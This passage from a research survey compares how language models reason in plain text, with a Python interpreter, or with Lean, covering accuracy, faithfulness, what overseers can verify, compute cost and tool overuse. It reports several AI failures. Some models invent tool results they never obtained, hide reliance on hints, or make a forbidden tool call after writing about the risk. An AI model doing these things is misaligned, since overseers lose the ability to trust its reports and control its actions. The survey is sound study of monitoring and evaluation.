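| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% → 25.1% | 54.2% → 56.6% | 65.0% → 68.5% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% → 45.7% | 40.2% → 40.9% | 81.5% → 78.8% | 45.4% |
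| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% → 40.5% | 50.9% → 52.8% | 77.9% → 57.8% | 58.6% |
| Average | 37.8% → 43.3% | 46.2% → 48.8% | 76.7% → 71.1% | 47.6% |

With Python, average accuracy rose, but all seven models left out more steps and six had lower step scores. The models made fewer mistakes in algebra and arithmetic and more in logic, assumptions and choice of strategy. The gap in reasoning generally widened as the number of tool calls grew.

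Two of the researchers also read 70 solutions, ten from each model, and found myopia in 54.3% of them. They had chosen the solutions most likely to show it, so the rate among all solutions is probably much lower.

### Testing the result

The average differences are small, but the results vary a good deal between models. In the direct comparison, GPT-5 preferred the Python solutions of o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models that gained most in accuracy (19.3 and 12.5 points, against an average of 1.3 for the other five). That comparison therefore doesn't show worse reasoning in the models that benefited most from the tool. However, Claude's step score fell by 20 points, so the two measures give opposite results for that model.

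Some of the comparisons also use few problems. GPT-4.1 answered only 246 of the 1,000 correctly without Python, which limits the number of pairs in which both answers are correct. Its text-only solutions won 54.4% of the time, which could easily be due to chance.

Each measure of reasoning has its own weakness:

- The miss rate penalizes a valid solution that takes a different route from the reference, as the researchers acknowledge.
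- The step scores put GPT-4.1-mini far above GPT-5. The researchers explain that process reward models struggle with long solutions that correct themselves, but this makes the scores a poor guide to the strongest models.
- GPT-5 judged solutions that included its own. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that the accuracy of smaller models as judges of proofs depends heavily on the prompt, and GPT-5's verdicts may too.

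Another possible explanation for the trend with the number of calls is that harder problems lead to more calls and are harder to justify fully. OpenAI also does not show the full chain of thought of o4-mini or GPT-5, so a step missing from the visible solution may have been in the hidden text.

Still, missing steps rose in all seven models, so Python probably makes written solutions slightly less complete on average.

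All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and there seems to be no published replication on 2026 models. The closest results don't compare models with and without tools. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), experts graded university-level proofs by models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models had learned the form of graduate-level reasoning but often got the precise logical implications wrong. Weak arguments are therefore a wider problem, and removing the interpreter would not necessarily solve it.

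### Training a model to justify its answers

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. In one, they used a sentence in the prompt to instruct the model to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution by mathematical reasoning.

The other method was direct preference optimization. In each training pair, the preferred response was a solution that GPT-4.1 wrote with the new prompt. GPT-4.1 then created the rejected response by rewriting a passage of that solution to rely on the program's output and skip steps. Both responses had the same intermediate and final results, so the model could not just learn to prefer correct answers.

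| Version of GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Miss rate | Step score | Wins against ordinary Python version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 24.6% | 48.1% | 88.6% | 54.4% |
| Python | 27.0% | 49.9% | 85.9% | – |
| Python with the new prompt | 25.1% | 49.4% | 82.9% | 52.7% |
| Python after preference training | 27.6% | 46.6% | 83.3% | 58.2% |

The prompt improved the comparisons but lost most of the gain in accuracy. Preference training kept that gain, and the trained model left out fewer steps than even the text-only version. But both remedies lowered the step score further.

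The training may also have changed the explanation more than the reasoning. A model could still get its answer from the code and then write a fuller justification. That would help a reader who wants a proof, but an investigator would learn less from it about how the model found the answer. The researchers had the resources to train only one model, so it's unclear whether the remedy works on others.

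### Three weak uses of a tool

Replacing a proof with a search over cases is one way to use a tool badly. Another of Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' examples asks for the largest number of cells that a chess piece can visit on a 7 × 7 board without repeating one. The piece starts in a corner and moves like a king, but can't stay in the same column. o4-mini produces the correct answer, 43, and its solution includes the fact that every move changes the column by one. But the solution gives the upper limit without proof, along with a suggestion to search for the path by computer. One more line would have proved the limit: the piece alternates between odd and even columns, and the even columns have 21 cells, so it can visit at most 22 cells in the odd ones, or 43 in total.

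A model can also copy a wrong value from its text into its code. Suppose it is asked whether 1² + 2² + … + 24² is a perfect square. It adds the squares in its text, gets 4,890, and runs a program to test whether 4,890 is a square. Python correctly returns `False`, but the sum is 4,900, which is 70². The model would have avoided the mistake by having Python do the addition too.

The most common weak use of tools may be confirming an answer the model has already reached. Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that most of the models they tested wrote their longest text before the first tool call, which they attribute largely to models using tools to confirm their own conclusions. Checking isn't always wasteful, though, because a check halfway through can catch an error before the rest of the solution depends on it. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues found that stronger models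 checked intermediate results and abandoned failed attempts more often than weaker ones did.

A check is useful only if the model acts on it. For *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) had a language model examine more than 32,000 trajectories from models trained to use an interpreter. Among the wrong answers, 40–60% involved a conflict between the model's own text and the tool's output, and in more than half of those conflicts the model followed its text. One task was to find the squared distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. Python correctly returned 17, but the model answered 18. Ignoring a correct output accounted for at least 15% of errors for every model and dataset they examined in detail.

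This is the opposite of myopia, since the model gives the tool's output too little weight. Xu and colleagues' remedy prompts the model to accept the output if its confidence in the code it has just written is high, and to think again otherwise. This raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 4.1 to 7.5 points.

### Which of them Lean prevents

Lean prevents a model from passing off a search as a proof, as long as the formal statement is faithful to the original problem. In the problem about six integers, the model could still have Lean check individual cases, but it would first have to prove that n is at most 6. For the same reason, forty examples would not be enough to prove the claim about n² + n + 41.

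Lean doesn't always catch a wrong value. If the model writes in its proof that the squares add up to 4,890, that step fails, but Lean accepts the number if the model puts it into the theorem as an assumption.

A model using Lean can still find an answer in words and confirm it afterwards. This is much less of a problem than with Python, because the finished proof justifies the theorem regardless of how the model found the answer.

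Models that check their work more also seem to do better in Lean. In *FormalProofBench* (2026), models that ran more Lean code tended to prove more of the 200 problems, although the correlation was modest. GPT-5 did well with very few runs, and Grok 4.1 Fast did poorly with many.

### What an overseer gains

An overseer, meaning a person or program that reviews a model's work, has to judge every step of text-only reasoning by reading it. Bai and colleagues point out that code expresses some steps formally, so the overseer can run them.

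Rerunning a call shows whether the code produces the stated output. The overseer can also change the code, for example by extending a search to larger numbers. If the interpreter keeps variables between calls, the overseer has to rerun the earlier calls as well.

An overseer can also test one claim without deciding whether the whole solution is right. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) did this with 50 olympiad problems that ask for a construction, such as a colouring or a tiling. A language model graded the written proof, and a Python program checked the construction. When a proof got a high grade but its construction failed, it often had a hidden gap. Some proofs asserted that the object existed, and others described it too vaguely to build. Zhang and colleagues therefore lower the grade of a proof whose construction fails.

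The tool's output is also a record that the model did not write, which matters because models sometimes invent tool results. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) found that several ways of strengthening a model's reasoning also made it hallucinate more when using tools. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe Thyme, a model that answers questions about images and can crop them with code. Thyme called its tools in fewer than 10% of the attempts they inspected, and it often reasoned as if it had cropped an image when it had not. A reader could spot this immediately from the software's log, but not from the model's text alone.

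### What stays unchecked

The log doesn't show whether the model chose the right calculation. The chemistry program described earlier, which used pressures in the wrong units, would give the same wrong answer every time an overseer reran it.

It also omits reasoning that the model never wrote down. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that, when models used a hint to reach an answer, their chain of thought mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. An interpreter would not reveal this either, because a model could take the answer from the hint and then run a valid program that confirms it.

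Nothing checks the text the model writes between calls. In the Lean proof repair described earlier, the model proposed one fix in words and wrote a different one in code. Lean accepted the code, and only a reader who compared the two would notice the mismatch.

Executed steps also don't reveal what the model is trying to achieve. A record of correct calculations is compatible with almost any aim, and an overseer has to guess why the model made those calls and not others. The overseer can at least use the log to see when the model's actions contradict what it writes. *Mind the GAP* tracks cases in which a model writes about a risk and then makes the forbidden tool call anyway, which someone who read only the reassuring text might miss.

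### Whether the text reflects how the model found its answer

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. It can be sound without being faithful, as when a model guesses an answer and then finds a valid proof of it.

To find out whether training with tools affects faithfulness, researchers would need to train the same model with and without an interpreter. They could then alter parts of the reasoning and see whether the answer changed. No such study seems to have been published, so all the evidence is indirect.

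The most encouraging evidence comes from *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models on tasks in which an intermediate step determines the answer. In one task, the model marks the items on a grading checklist as true or false and then adds up the score, so if the researchers change an item, the score should change too. On three of the four tasks, the share of consistent answers fell by about 18 to 23 percentage points on average when the model also had to follow such edits.

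The effect was largest when a model could get the answer another way. Qwen3-235B had to trace the variables in a short Python function and give the result. Its answer matched its own trace 74% of the time, but matched both the original and the edited trace only 16% of the time. The model probably worked out the result from the function itself, which is a sensible response to a faulty trace but means the trace didn't determine the answer.

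Somov and colleagues then had eight models pass the checklist or trace to a program that computed the answer. The gap fell below 3 points in most cases. However, they counted the program's output as the model's answer, so the model could not override it. The models in Xu and colleagues' work could, and often did. Somov and colleagues also tested only access to a tool, not the effects of training with one.

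*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) gives some evidence that, on one task, the benefit of code came from executing it and not just from writing it. The researchers let a model solve one step of the task with code, left the program and its output in the context, and then took away the interpreter for the next step. The model could revise its prediction up to three times, but neither revision nor the earlier program helped much.

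The evidence from models trained to work with images is less encouraging. Hou and colleagues tested DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, which learned to crop images through reinforcement learning. At least one crop contained the relevant object in only 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's. The other correct answers must have come from something else, such as the full image or clues in the answer options. *FaithEyes* (2026) attributes part of the problem to rewarding any tool call followed by a correct answer, whether or not the call helped.

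If so, a different reward should help. Hou and colleagues trained their own model, CodeV, using a judge that decided whether each tool output contained useful evidence. The judge saw the question and the output but never the model's text or code, so the model couldn't earn the reward with a persuasive explanation. CodeV used its tools faithfully about 1.3 to 2 times as often as other tool-using models, with similar or better accuracy. But a judge can more easily decide whether a cropped image contains an object than whether a calculation contributes to a proof.

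Studies of training without tools suggest that the effect depends on the method. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) used reinforcement learning to shorten the reasoning of three models. Their reasoning mostly became a worse guide to their answers on related questions, but it usually still showed when a change to the input had influenced the answer. These results may not carry over to training with an interpreter, which also moves work out of the text but puts it in code that an overseer can read. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), training aimed at faithfulness made shortcuts more visible in the reasoning, including on code-repair tasks that a model could pass by cheating.

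### The hopeful and sceptical positions

*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) is strongly optimistic. It compares AI's informal mathematics, "refereed by a compiler", to how human mathematicians work, and adds that Lean checks proofs better than people can. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, however, warn that correct answers can hide flawed reasoning that depends on the tool.

Both can be right, because they are judging different things. If Lean accepts a proof and the formal statement matches the intended theorem, the theorem holds even if the model's commentary is confused. When only a Python search supports the answer, the written argument has to prove whatever the search doesn't, and the sceptics have good reason to worry about it. *Calabi-Yau at 50* offers no evidence that the commentary is faithful.

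Researchers have studied readability even less. THINC writes hundreds of lines of code per answer, with its reasoning in the comments. A programmer may find this easier to check than pages of algebra, but a mathematician who doesn't program may find it much harder. There seems to be no experiment in which people look for errors in solutions from the same model trained with and without tools.

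## Costs and side effects compared with text-only reasoning

Calling an outside program can save computing time or waste it, and training a model to make the calls can change how it behaves on other tasks. Developers can also train a language model to grade proofs written in ordinary language, which requires no outside program.

### Where the time goes

A language model processes prompt tokens much faster than it generates new ones. It processes the whole prompt in parallel, in a phase called prefill, whose speed depends mainly on how fast the GPU calculates. It then generates new tokens one at a time. For each one, the GPU has to load the stored computations for all the earlier tokens, called the key-value cache, so memory speed limits generation.

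A tool call slows reasoning in three ways. The model has to wait while the program runs. While it waits, a busy server may delete the model's key-value cache to make room for other requests, and the model then has to process its whole context again. The tool's output also stays in the context, which makes every later token slower to generate.

Su and colleagues, in work presented at the ACL conference in 2026, combine the last two costs in a measure called prefill token equivalents (PTE). One unit is the cost of reading one token. For an attempt with k turns,

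PTE = Σ (P_i + γ · L_i · W_i), summed over i from 1 to k

P_i is the number of tokens the model processes at the start of turn i, L_i is the length of its context at that point, and W_i is the number of tokens it then generates. The measure assumes that the server loses the cache at every call, so P_i equals L_i. The constant γ is the ratio of the resources used in loading one cached token to those used in processing a new one. On an Nvidia H100 GPU, γ ranges from 0.00068 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.00625 for Llama 3.1 8B.

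For Qwen3-32B, γ is 0.002. Suppose this model reads a 500-token problem, writes 1,000 tokens including a program, gets 500 tokens of program output, and writes a 500-token answer.

| Turn | Context at start | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 0.002 × 500 × 1,000 = 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.002 × 2,000 × 500 = 2,000 | 4,000 |

The attempt takes 5,500 units. If the server had kept the cache, the model would have read only the 500 new tokens in turn 2, and the total would have been 4,000. Without the cache, if the program had printed 5,000 tokens instead of 500, the total would have been 14,500. Half of the extra 9,000 units would have come from reading the output and half from writing more slowly afterwards.

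The measure gives too low a figure for text-only reasoning because it fixes the context length at the start of each turn. If the same model solved the problem in a single turn of 10,000 tokens, the formula would give 10,500 units. But the context grows as the model writes, averaging about 5,500 tokens, and accounting for this raises the figure to about 110,500. The measure also leaves out the time the tool takes to run, so a Lean check that lasts a minute counts no more than a Python call that lasts a third of a second.

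PTE still seems to predict the model's own running time better than token counts do. Su and colleagues sent 256 requests at once to DeepSeek-V3.2 and found a correlation of 0.93 between PTE and generation time, compared with −0.38 for token count. They give a sample size of 100, but their p-value for the token-count correlation fits a sample of only about 11, so the evidence may be weaker than it looks.

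### Why token counts mislead

A short program can replace thousands of tokens of written calculation, but the model may have to reread earlier text after each call, which the token count leaves out. Of the two student models described earlier, the GPT-OSS student made 29 calls in about 37,000 tokens, and the MiniMax student made about one call in 68,000. If the server lost the cache at every call, and the calls came at regular intervals, the GPT-OSS student would reread more than half a million tokens and the MiniMax student at most about 80,000. The MiniMax student would still write more tokens, so which approach is cheaper to run depends on the model and the server.

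Failed proofs in Lean can make an attempt much longer. A model that writes a 2,000-token proof five times, and gets 300 tokens of error messages each time, adds 11,500 tokens to its context for a single proof. Most of that text is repetition, so there is less new reasoning than the token count suggests, but the model still has to process it all.

### Four wasteful patterns

Su and colleagues identified four inefficient patterns and measured each in a setting where it was especially clear, so the shares in the table are not typical of models in general. The last column compares attempts that show the pattern with attempts in the same setting that don't.

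| Pattern | Setting | Share of attempts | Relative PTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model finds the answer in words, then runs code to confirm it | Qwen3-235B-Instruct on MATH500 | 81% | 1.77 |
| The model switches between different kinds of tools | DeepSeek-V3.1 on questions needing search and calculation | 59% | 2.42 |
| The code fails or prints nothing, often because the model forgot to print the result | Qwen2.5-72B on AIME 2024 | 33% | 2.15 |
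| The model writes calls in the wrong format | Tongyi DeepResearch on factual questions | 100% | – |

The wrong-format calls came from a model trained on one fixed set of tool descriptions. Renaming its `search` tool to `google_search_tool` broke its calls.

Some of this waste may come from models following their instructions when they mix tools or confirm their answers. The one prompt that Su and colleagues print in full includes instructions to collect data from the web before calculating in Python, and to verify every calculation in Python before answering.

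### What training costs on other tasks

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* tested whether training in Lean had weakened the model's ordinary reasoning by comparing it with the same company's earlier general model, LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, on eight tasks that don't involve Lean.

| Task | Earlier general model | LongCat-Flash-Prover |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| HMMT 2025 | 93.4% | 90.8% |
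| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad problems) | 78.6% | 77.3% |
| AMO-Bench, English (hard mathematics) | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| AMO-Bench, Chinese | 56.8% | 57.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 82.8% | 81.8% |
| OJBench (programming) | 42.2% | 41.8% |

The prover scored lower on six tasks and slightly higher on two. The losses are small, about half a question on AIME 2025. The team attributes them to the formal training and considers them acceptable. However, the team trained the prover from an earlier base model, not from the comparison model, so other differences in training may have contributed.

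The team also trained the model on conversation, coding and other general examples to preserve its ordinary reasoning. Without such a mixture, the loss can be much larger. One small model lost 20 points on text-only reasoning after training only on tool use.

### Calls to tools the model does not have

Stronger reasoning can also make a model more likely to invent a tool or use the wrong one. *The Reasoning Trap* measures this with requests based on 296 tools, in two settings. In one, the user asks for a tool by name, but the model has no tools. In the other, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Another language model judges the responses, and the correct one in both settings is to say that the required tool is missing.

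The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on a separate set of tool-use tasks. One version had to reason before each call, and the other called tools directly.

| Version | Error rate, no tool | Error rate, irrelevant tool | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
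| Trained to reason first | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| The same, after preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The researchers attribute most of the increase to the reasoning step. But the version that reasoned first also learned the task much better, which may have made it more likely to call tools. Their better evidence is that error rates also rose when they trained the model only on GSM8K word problems, without tools.

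The effect was much smaller in newer models. Turning on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode raised its error rate from 4.1% to 5.4% with no tool, a difference of about four requests. With an irrelevant tool, the rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%. For Qwen3-32B, the rate rose from 5.1% to 8.8% with no tool and from 46.6% to 50.7% with an irrelevant tool.

Telling the trained model not to use tools it didn't have barely helped. Preference training on honest responses helped much more, but the model also became worse at using the tools it did have (last row).

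### Using tools too often

Models also call tools they don't need. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) had models attempt each GSM8K question eight times using text alone. They classed a question as simple for a model if the model answered it correctly in at least half of its attempts. When then given tools, six leading models made nearly as many calls per simple question (0.53) as per complex one (0.58). Their average accuracy fell from 93.2% to 86.4% on simple questions and rose from 16.4% to 46.0% on complex ones.

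Part of both changes probably comes from the researchers using the same text-only attempts to sort the questions and to score the models. Lucky attempts raised the text-only score on the simple set, and unlucky ones lowered it on the complex set. GPT-5.2 lost 4.3 points on simple questions, but it averaged only 0.1 tool calls per question, so it can have used a tool on at most about a tenth of them. Gemini 3's loss of 11.5 points is harder to explain this way.

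Models seem to be bad at deciding when to use tools. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls on questions it answered correctly in more than 90% of 1,024 text-only attempts. It often made no calls on questions it almost always got wrong.

Outcome rewards contribute to the problem, because a correct answer gets the same reward however many calls the model made. Zeng and colleagues added an efficiency term to the reward, which reduced calls by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one without lowering accuracy. They also tried preference training that favoured correct answers with few calls, which reduced calls by 82.8% in a 32-billion-parameter model and raised accuracy by 3%.

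Prompting is a cruder way to reduce unnecessary tool calls. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that prompts discouraging tool use also removed necessary calls on hard tasks. Asking models to reason before acting sometimes made results worse. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 83.1% to 47.9% because it described the calls it would make but never made a valid one.

A better approach is to penalize tool calls based on whether the model needs the tool. The training method in *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) includes attempts without tools and discourages calls mainly on questions where those attempts succeed. It improved accuracy and reduced unnecessary calls across nine benchmarks, although the models had only 3 or 7 billion parameters.

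### Proofs in words, graded by a trained verifier

A language model that grades proofs written in ordinary language is a serious alternative to Lean. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained such a grader in *DeepSeekMath-V2* and used its grades as rewards for a model that writes proofs. Mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The grader then learned to write an analysis of each proof and predict its score.

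A verifier trained only on scores could predict the right one while inventing faults that aren't there. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults were real and justified the score. If s is the expert's score, s′ the prediction and m the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis, a correctly formatted response earns

(1 − |s′ − s|) · m

With this reward, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

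The proof-writing model also has to grade its own work. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the quality of its self-assessment. A proof that scores 0 still earns 0.24 if the model criticizes it accurately, but earns nothing if the model presents it as perfect.

As the proof-writing model improved, its mistakes became harder to spot. The researchers then labeled proofs automatically by running the verifier many times on each one and using the meta-verifier to confirm any faults the verifier found. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely.

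For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, which makes 4,096 checks. Each later round can produce another 512 proofs, for up to 16 rounds. Expert graders gave the system 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human scored 90, and judged that it fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

A system described in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) accepts a proof only if eight separate checks all accept it. If each check misses a certain flaw half the time and their errors are independent, all eight will miss it only 0.4% of the time. But if each check also wrongly rejects 5% of correct proofs, the system will reject about a third of correct proofs. Repeating the checks won't help much with flaws they all tend to miss. The system's F1 score, which penalizes both kinds of error, was 82.1 out of 100,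 and it did substantially better than GPT-5.5.

### Reliability, cost and coverage

Lean is more reliable than these verifiers if the formal statement matches the original problem, but developers often rely on a language model to judge that. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to olympiad problems and had 20 language models grade them. Two human experts had an agreement score of 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and no model agreed with the experts that closely. In *QEDBENCH*, the most lenient graders remained too generous even when they had a marking scheme or only had to choose between pass and fail.

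Grading proofs written in ordinary language can be very cheap. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best inexpensive open models were statistically no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at pass/fail decisions, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. Lean usually checks a finished proof in seconds, and most of the compute goes into finding a proof that compiles. Seed-Prover 1.5 used about 10 days on one chip for each PutnamBench problem.

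Proofs in words can also draw on any published mathematics, while a Lean proof needs every definition and earlier result to be formalized. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) notes that Mathlib lacks Lebesgue's criterion for Riemann integrability, a standard theorem, so a model that needs it in Lean has to prove it first. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), which compares submissions with different levels of formality, the first correct solutions to three questions had no Lean proof, but only submissions with Lean had code that the reviewer judged correct.

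Developers can also combine the two approaches. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step of a written proof with a formal step, and the result of checking the formal step in Lean becomes the label for the written one. The resulting 10,634 labelled proofs are used to train a verifier that takes only ordinary language as input. Lean therefore adds computation during training but not when the verifier later checks a proof.

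### Why pursue formal proof at all?

ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* discusses whether Lean is worth the extra compute, since models can now write rigorous proofs in words with far less. It argues that Lean is worthwhile in part because it removes undetected errors from proofs, and in part because it gives a model a place to explore and learn from reliable feedback.

The argument for training with Lean is strong, but DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that a model can also improve with a trained verifier instead. However, such a verifier may make the same mistakes as the model that writes the proofs, and that model may learn to exploit them. Lean has had faults too, but developers can fix them and then recheck every proof.

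ByteDance's developers have a language model look for false lemmas in proof sketches because this takes less computation than disproving them in Lean. They also warn that research problems often depend on many earlier papers, which someone would have to formalize first.

### Choosing between text, Python and Lean

The results below come from different models and tests, so each supports only the choice in its own row.

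| Task | Reasonable choice | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| A short question the model already answers reliably | Text | Zeng and colleagues found that tools lowered average accuracy on simple questions from 93.2% to 86.4% in six leading models |
| A long calculation or a search through many cases | Python | With 256 attempts, Lin and Xu's model solved 82.0% of hard competition problems with Python, and the text-only model 68.4% |
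| A science question that needs little calculation | Text | THINC-4B scored 66.5% on GPQA-Diamond with Python, and its starting model 66.3% in text |
| A competition proof for a human reader | Text with a trained verifier | The model that Shao and colleagues trained scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam |
| A research question that Lean's library may not cover | Text with expert review | In *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, the first correct solutions to three questions had no Lean proof |
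| A theorem that people must trust without reading the proof | Lean | *Seed-Prover 1.5* reports Lean proofs for 580 of 660 Putnam problems |
| A hard theorem when the main idea is missing | Text first, then Lean | Numina-Lean-Agent solved 11 of 12 Putnam problems with a tool that wrote proofs in words, and 4 without it |
| Training a model to write formal proofs | Lean with strict checks | In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, the model trained with stricter checks produced 499 valid proofs, compared with 286 for the other |
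| An argument with vague or disputed premises | Text with human judgement | In VeriCoT, biomedical answers that passed the formal check were only 2.9 points more accurate than answers overall |
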